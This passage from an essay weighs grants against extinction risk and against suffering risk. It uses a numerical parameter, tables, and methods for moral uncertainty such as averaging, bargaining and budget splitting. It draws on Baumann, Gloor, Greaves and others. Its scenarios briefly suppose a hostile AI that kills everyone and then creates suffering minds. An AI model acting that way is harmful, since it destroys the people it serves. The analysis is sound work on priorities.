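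Survival is worth 1 − 0.01(1 + *w*) on average, so A gains 0.0001 × (1 − 0.01(1 + *w*)) and B gains 0.000001 × (1 + *w*). In millionths of a good future, the unit used in the table, A gains 99 − *w* and B gains 1 + *w*. The table's third column covers the case where an AI kills everyone and may then cause a catastrophe itself.

| *w* | A, if extinction ends everything | A, if the AI may cause a catastrophe afterwards | B |
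|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98 | 99 | 2 |
| 49 | 50 | 99 | 50 |
| 98 | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| 99 | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| 1,000 | −901 | 99 | 1,001 |

If extinction ends everything, as it might after a pandemic, B is better once *w* exceeds 49. If *w* exceeds 99, A does harm, because the survivors' 1% chance of catastrophe outweighs their 99% chance of a good future. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew, 2022) makes the same point without numbers: efforts to secure a long happy future also make a long miserable one more likely.

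But the funder's first team wants to stop AI from killing everyone, and an AI that did so could go on to create suffering minds. Suppose the chance of this is also 1%. Extinction is then worth −0.01*w* instead of 0. The risk of catastrophe is now the same whether or not humanity survives, so it cancels out. A gains 0.000099 whatever *w* is, so it never does harm, and B is better only if *w* exceeds 98.

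*Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction* points out that the value of preventing extinction depends on what would replace us. If the AI had a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe after killing everyone, A would gain 99 + *w* and would beat B however bad the catastrophe was. The funder could therefore choose between A and B by learning more about what a hostile AI would do, without deciding on *w*.

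The answer also depends on the assumption that A changes its risk by a hundred times as much as B changes its own. If B were only a tenth as effective as assumed, *w* would have to be about 90 for B to rank above A in the pandemic case, and 989 in the AI case. The threshold is lower in the pandemic case because A gets worse as *w* rises, so B can overtake it without achieving much, whereas in the AI case B can overtake A only through its own benefits.

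A total utilitarian could be anywhere in the table, depending on the facts. If the catastrophe created as many tormented minds as the good future would have created happy ones, and their torment were a hundred times as intense as the happiness, *w* would be 100. In Althaus and Gloor's future, one individual in ten billion is unhappy. That future is nearly as good as one with no unhappy individuals, so *w* would be almost −1 and B would gain almost nothing.

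On a lexical view, *w* is larger than any number. In the pandemic case, A raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.000001 and B lowers it by the same amount, so someone with this view would fund B, and would rather fund neither than fund A. In the AI case with equal risks, A leaves the chance of catastrophe unchanged, so they would still choose B but would prefer funding A to funding neither. If the AI had a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe after killing everyone, A would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.000002, twice as much as B, so even strict priority for preventing suffering would favour A, the team working on extinction.

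This assumes the good future contains no suffering above the threshold. If it contained any, as the present world probably does, a lexical view would rank the good future below extinction too, and A would look much worse.

### Averaging across moral views

Many people won't be able to settle on one value of *w*. Suppose the pandemic case applies and the funder is torn between a view on which *w* is 1 and a suffering-focused view on which it is 1,000.

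The simplest response is to act on the view that seems most likely. In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) object that the result depends on how we divide up the views. If the funder gives 40% credence to total utilitarianism and 60% to suffering-focused ethics, the funder acts on suffering-focused ethics. But if we divide that 60% equally among three versions of suffering-focused ethics, total utilitarianism becomes the most likely view, although the funder's beliefs haven't changed.

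In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) instead defend weighting each view's verdict by our credence in it and taking the average. This treats moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty. If both views agree on the value of a good future, the funder can simply average *w*. With equal credences, the average is 500.5, so A does harm and B is much better.

B would still win if the funder gave the suffering-focused view only 5% credence. The more extreme the view, the less credence it needs to decide the matter. If it set *w* at a million, a credence of one in 20,000 would be enough, and a lexical view would need only a credence above zero.

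Averaging can also favour preventing extinction. Greaves and Ord compare total utilitarianism with a view on which only the people who already exist count. They suppose that humanity would otherwise last another million years, with seven billion people in each century, and that everyone now alive could give up 0.1% of their lifetime welfare to cut the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. Total utilitarianism favours this sacrifice 99 times as strongly as the other view opposes it, so averaging favours the sacrifice if we think total utilitarianism is more than about 1% as likely as the other view.

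Rozendal (2019), in *Uncertainty About the Expected Moral Value of the Long Term*, notes that as populations grow, the stakes grow without limit on views that give suffering extra weight as well as on total utilitarianism. Where these views conflict, the one with more at stake determines the average. Someone can therefore use averaging to support either of the funder's proposals, depending on which extreme views they include.

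The result also depends on how we compare the scales of different views. So far, a good future has counted for the same amount on both views, which gives the suffering-focused view much more influence because its values range from 1 to −1,000. If we instead rescale both views so that the distance between the best and worst outcomes is the same on each, the gains become 49 for A and 1 for B when *w* is 1, and −0.9 for A and 1 for B when *w* is 1,000. With equal credences, A's expected gain is then about 24 times B's, and the funder would have to be more than 96% confident in the suffering-focused view to choose B, up from 5% before the rescaling.

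Greaves and Ord consider whether results like theirs refute averaging. They agree that a minuscule credence that setting cats on fire for fun is good shouldn't determine anyone's decisions, but point out that people sensibly insure their homes against fires that will probably never happen. They think total utilitarianism is plausible enough to be treated like the risk of a house fire. A suffering-focused view with a credence of 10% and a *w* of 1,000 seems plausible enough too. But letting a one-in-a-billion credence in a lexical view determine the budget would be fanatical, and a funder who averages needs some way to prevent it.

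### Dividing the money

Another response is to divide the budget. In an example from the Happier Lives Institute's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, a donor with 60% credence in a view that favours global health gives 60% of her donations to global health. Open Philanthropy, which directs the giving of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, already does something similar by splitting money among different "worldviews" (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025, *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*).

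If our funder gives each view 50% credence and divides the money accordingly, each programme gets half. Suppose half the money buys half the effect. With *w* at 1, the split is worth half of 98 plus half of 2, or 50. With *w* at 1,000, it is worth half of −901 plus half of 1,001, which is also 50. On both views, the split is better than spending nothing, but only because B removes exactly as much risk of catastrophe as A adds. If the funder gave the suffering-focused view 10% credence and B 10% of the money, the result would be worth about −711 on that view.

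Kaczmarek and colleagues give an example where splitting money between moral views achieves nothing. Jane thinks it equally likely that creating happy people is very good or very bad, so she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme. Their effects cancel out. Bed nets against malaria are the second-best option on both views, and spending everything on them would have been better on either.

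They therefore propose treating each view as an agent that owns a share of the money and can make deals with the others. To choose between deals, they use a rule from the mathematician John Nash. The rule is to work out how much each view would gain from a deal, compared with every view spending its share separately, and to choose the deal for which the product of these gains is largest.

Suppose a third team, C, could lower the chance of AI-caused extinction by 0.00009, and that extinction of this kind carries the same 1% chance of catastrophe as survival. C then gains 89.1 whatever *w* is. With equal credences, giving C the whole budget is better on both views than splitting it between A and B, which is worth only 50 on each. Nash's rule gives about 80% to C, 20% to B and nothing to A. This allocation is worth about 270 on the suffering-focused view, roughly three times the value of giving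 C everything, and still about 72 on the other view.

Bargaining handles extreme views much better than averaging does. Raising *w* from 1,000 to a trillion would increase B's share only from about 20% to 22%, because the suffering-focused view is still allotted just half the money and any deal must also benefit the rival view. For the same reason, a funder with 1% credence in a religion that warns of hell would owe missionaries about 1% of the budget rather than all of it. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider only views that assign numerical values, so their method doesn't cover a strictly lexical view, but the 22% figure suggests what would happen with a nearly lexical one.

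The original funder, though, could afford only one proposal and could not split the grant. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest giving each view a chance of deciding equal to its credence, and allowing trades between views before the draw. The funder could then hold the draw or choose whichever option is most likely to win. With only A and B available and equal credences, this amounts to tossing a coin. If C is also available, it is the most likely winner.

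The result can also depend on which decisions we consider together. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, by Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, gives the example of Jenny, who has to decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to fund homeless shelters or efforts to prevent extinction. One of her two moral views gives most weight to the first decision, and the other to the second. If the views bargain over both decisions at once, each prevails on the one to which it gives most weight, but this trade is impossible if they bargain over one decision at a time. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that people should consider together all the decisions they can make now. This is sensible advice for funders, who can usually plan a year's grants at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open whether bargaining is better than averaging on adjusted scales.

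### Measures that most views favour

A funder who distrusts both methods can look for work that is good on nearly every view. DiGiovanni argues that preventing severe suffering often qualifies, because people agree that such suffering is bad even when they disagree about what is good. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* develops the idea with Althaus and Gloor's lottery analogy, in which removing the worst outcomes raises the average value of the tickets we already hold, whether or not we want to buy more.

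It recommends working on conditions that make several kinds of disaster more likely, such as powerful people's readiness to inflict suffering. The worst outcomes probably occur when several such conditions coincide and strengthen one another. If so, keeping all of them at moderately safe levels would be better than eliminating one and neglecting the rest. This approach also reduces the need to predict which route to catastrophe is most likely.

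However, a funder's money may add little to work that already has broad support. DiGiovanni gives the example of political polarisation, which many people already try to reduce for reasons unrelated to suffering risks. People who agree on an aim may also disagree about the means. Everybody would like a lower risk of catastrophe, but if a programme lowers it by making humanity's survival less likely, people who put a high value on the future will object.

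### Baumann's case for a moderate focus

Baumann thinks such measures, like improving the political system and reducing malevolence, can make part of the debate unnecessary. He still tries to judge how much priority suffering risks deserve overall, and finds serious arguments on both sides.

One argument against acting now is that later generations may be better placed to solve many of these problems. Baumann answers that, if so, we can save and invest money until better opportunities arise. As a compromise, he also suggests improving the state of civilisation over the next century or two and hoping that the benefits last. Neither answer works well if powerful AI arrives soon and determines the course of the future, since the savings might come too late.

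The case for hope is that technology should make it easier to get what we want without causing suffering, and that few people want to cause harm for its own sake. Many measures of human welfare have also improved. Baumann calls this weak evidence because the future is so uncertain, and he thinks the rapid growth of factory farming makes pessimism more plausible. Factory farming shows that indifference is enough to cause suffering on a very large scale, but it doesn't show that people will stay indifferent.

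He also discusses biases that might distort our judgement. Thinking about terrible futures is depressing, so people may dismiss them. We also tend to feel it is more important to help ten people out of ten than ten out of a hundred, which makes abolishing a small amount of suffering look more worthwhile than slightly reducing a vast amount. Other biases work in the opposite direction: people overestimate how much they can control, and treat a plausible story as if it were certain. The last bias seems especially dangerous here, because accounts of how AI might cause a catastrophe have many steps, and a reader who finds each step plausible can easily forget to multiply the probabilities.

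Some people would weigh many separate considerations rather than rely on any single chain of reasoning. This approach tends to count against unusual conclusions, but Baumann doubts that it clearly counts against a focus on suffering risks, since several separate reasons also support that focus. One is that few people take expected value seriously in moral questions or care as much about future beings as about present ones, so we should expect conclusions based on these ideas to sound strange even if they are right.

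These arguments support Baumann's own moderate conclusion better than the claim that suffering risks should come first. Most of them are reasons to take the risks seriously, and few help establish how large *w* is or how much a programme like B could achieve.

### Specialising within a shared portfolio

A funder doesn't have to represent every moral view alone, because others fund programmes too. In the pandemic case, A gains 99 − *w* and B gains 1 + *w*, so together they gain 100 whatever *w* is. Someone with a suffering-focused view could therefore accept the pair while rejecting A alone. But if funders together supported ten programmes like A for each one like B, the total would be 991 − 9*w*, which is negative once *w* exceeds about 110. The best use of the next grant therefore depends on how existing funding is balanced, which a funder who split each grant by their own credences would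 ignore.

Lukas Gloor argues that a community of people who want to improve the long-term future should set its priorities this way. He thinks there is no uniquely correct answer in population ethics, so the community's portfolio should reflect the range of views its members hold. Each person can then specialise in the work they do better than others could, even if they would personally rank other work first.

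A small example shows how everyone can benefit. In a year, Ana, who studies how AI systems learn, could complete six projects on either extinction or suffering risks. Ben, who studies pandemics, could complete five on extinction or one on suffering risks. If each divides the year equally between the two, they finish 5.5 projects on extinction and 3.5 on suffering risks. If Ben works only on extinction, and Ana spends one month on extinction and eleven on suffering risks, they still finish 5.5 on extinction, but they also finish 5.5 on suffering risks, two more than before.

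Gloor believes AI alignment researchers are often in Ana's position. Many of the people who first worked on suffering risks came to them through their moral views and didn't specialise in how AI systems are built and trained, but many promising measures require that knowledge. Baumann instead sees a comparative advantage in people who reason well about abstract questions across several fields and are strongly motivated to reduce suffering. The two claims are compatible, because the people Baumann describes may be best at working out which risks matter, while alignment researchers may be best at changing the systems that create them.

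Gloor also thinks people worry too much about whether alignment research as a whole raises or lowers suffering risks. AI companies would try to align their systems anyway, so one more researcher probably has only a small effect in either direction. Work aimed directly at the worst outcomes should have a larger effect. The community could therefore support both alignment research and this targeted work and still reduce suffering risks overall, if people do enough of the targeted work and it is as effective as Gloor hopes.

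He also gives moral reasons for sharing. People should help others' values when they can do so greatly with little sacrifice of their own, and should avoid greatly harming others' values when the sacrifice is reasonable. He compares those who want a vast future population to parents who want many children, and who should take precautions so that none of the children ends up predictably miserable. This argument appeals even to people who expect the future to be good on the whole. A weakness of the portfolio is that a view's influence depends on how many members hold it, which may reflect who happened to join the community rather than whether the view is right.

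### Common errors

A funder can easily count neglect twice. When few people work on a problem, the best opportunities may still be available, so a grant may achieve more. But B's figure of 0.000001 is already an estimate of what the grant would achieve, given what everyone else is doing. A funder who then multiplies it by ten because suffering risks are neglected lowers the value of *w* at which B wins from 49 to about 8 in the pandemic case. The funder can check for this by asking whether the estimate would fall if a thousand other people took up the same work. If so, the estimate already accounts for neglect. Baumann adds that we should count the people who will work on the problem later, which makes it less neglected than it looks today.

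Another mistake is to treat work against extinction as the only alternative. Baumann traces this to the habit of asking whether the future will contain more happiness than suffering. If the answer is yes, preventing extinction seems the natural thing to do. He would rather ask how much suffering we could prevent and how much happiness we could create with the same resources. *S-risks, X-risks, and Ideal Futures* points out that if very bad futures are unlikely and good ones vary greatly in value, turning a moderately good future into an excellent one could matter more than preventing extinction. Suppose humanity will almost certainly survive, and another programme has a one-in-5,000 chance of making a good future twice as good. That programme gains about 198 millionths, which is more than A gains in either column of the table, and more than B gains unless *w* exceeds about 197.

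The same error can affect our estimate of what B achieves if it succeeds. The calculation assumed that a good future replaces the catastrophe. If B only halved the suffering, it would gain *w*/2 instead of 1 + *w*, and in the pandemic case *w* would have to be above 66 for B to beat A.

Another mistake is to count the same consideration more than once in *w*, which combines how many victims there are, how intensely they suffer and how much moral weight suffering has compared with equally intense happiness. *Descriptive Population Ethics and Its Relevance for Cause Prioritization* separates the moral part, a person's exchange rate between good and bad (the "N-ratio"), from the factual part, the amount of bad they expect for each unit of good (the "E-ratio").

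Suppose a catastrophe would have a tenth as many victims as the good future would have happy beings, and the torment would be fifty times as intense as the happiness. For someone who gives equal moral weight to each unit of suffering and happiness, *w* is 0.1 × 50, or 5, and A is better. If they then give suffering fifty times the moral weight because torment is so intense, they have counted its intensity twice. Now *w* is 250, and B is better in both cases. They can catch the mistake by imagining a milder torment with fewer victims, which should lower their estimate of *w* but not the moral weight they give each unit of suffering, unless they think more intense suffering deserves extra weight per unit.

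Keeping these parts separate also helps people find out why they disagree. In *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, Baumann said that moral and factual disagreements both play a significant role. Two people might each set *w* at 100, one because they give suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness, and the other because they weigh the two equally but expect torment to be a hundred times as intense. If researchers showed that digital minds can feel only mild pain, the second person should lower *w* to match, but the first should lower it only if they had expected worse pain.
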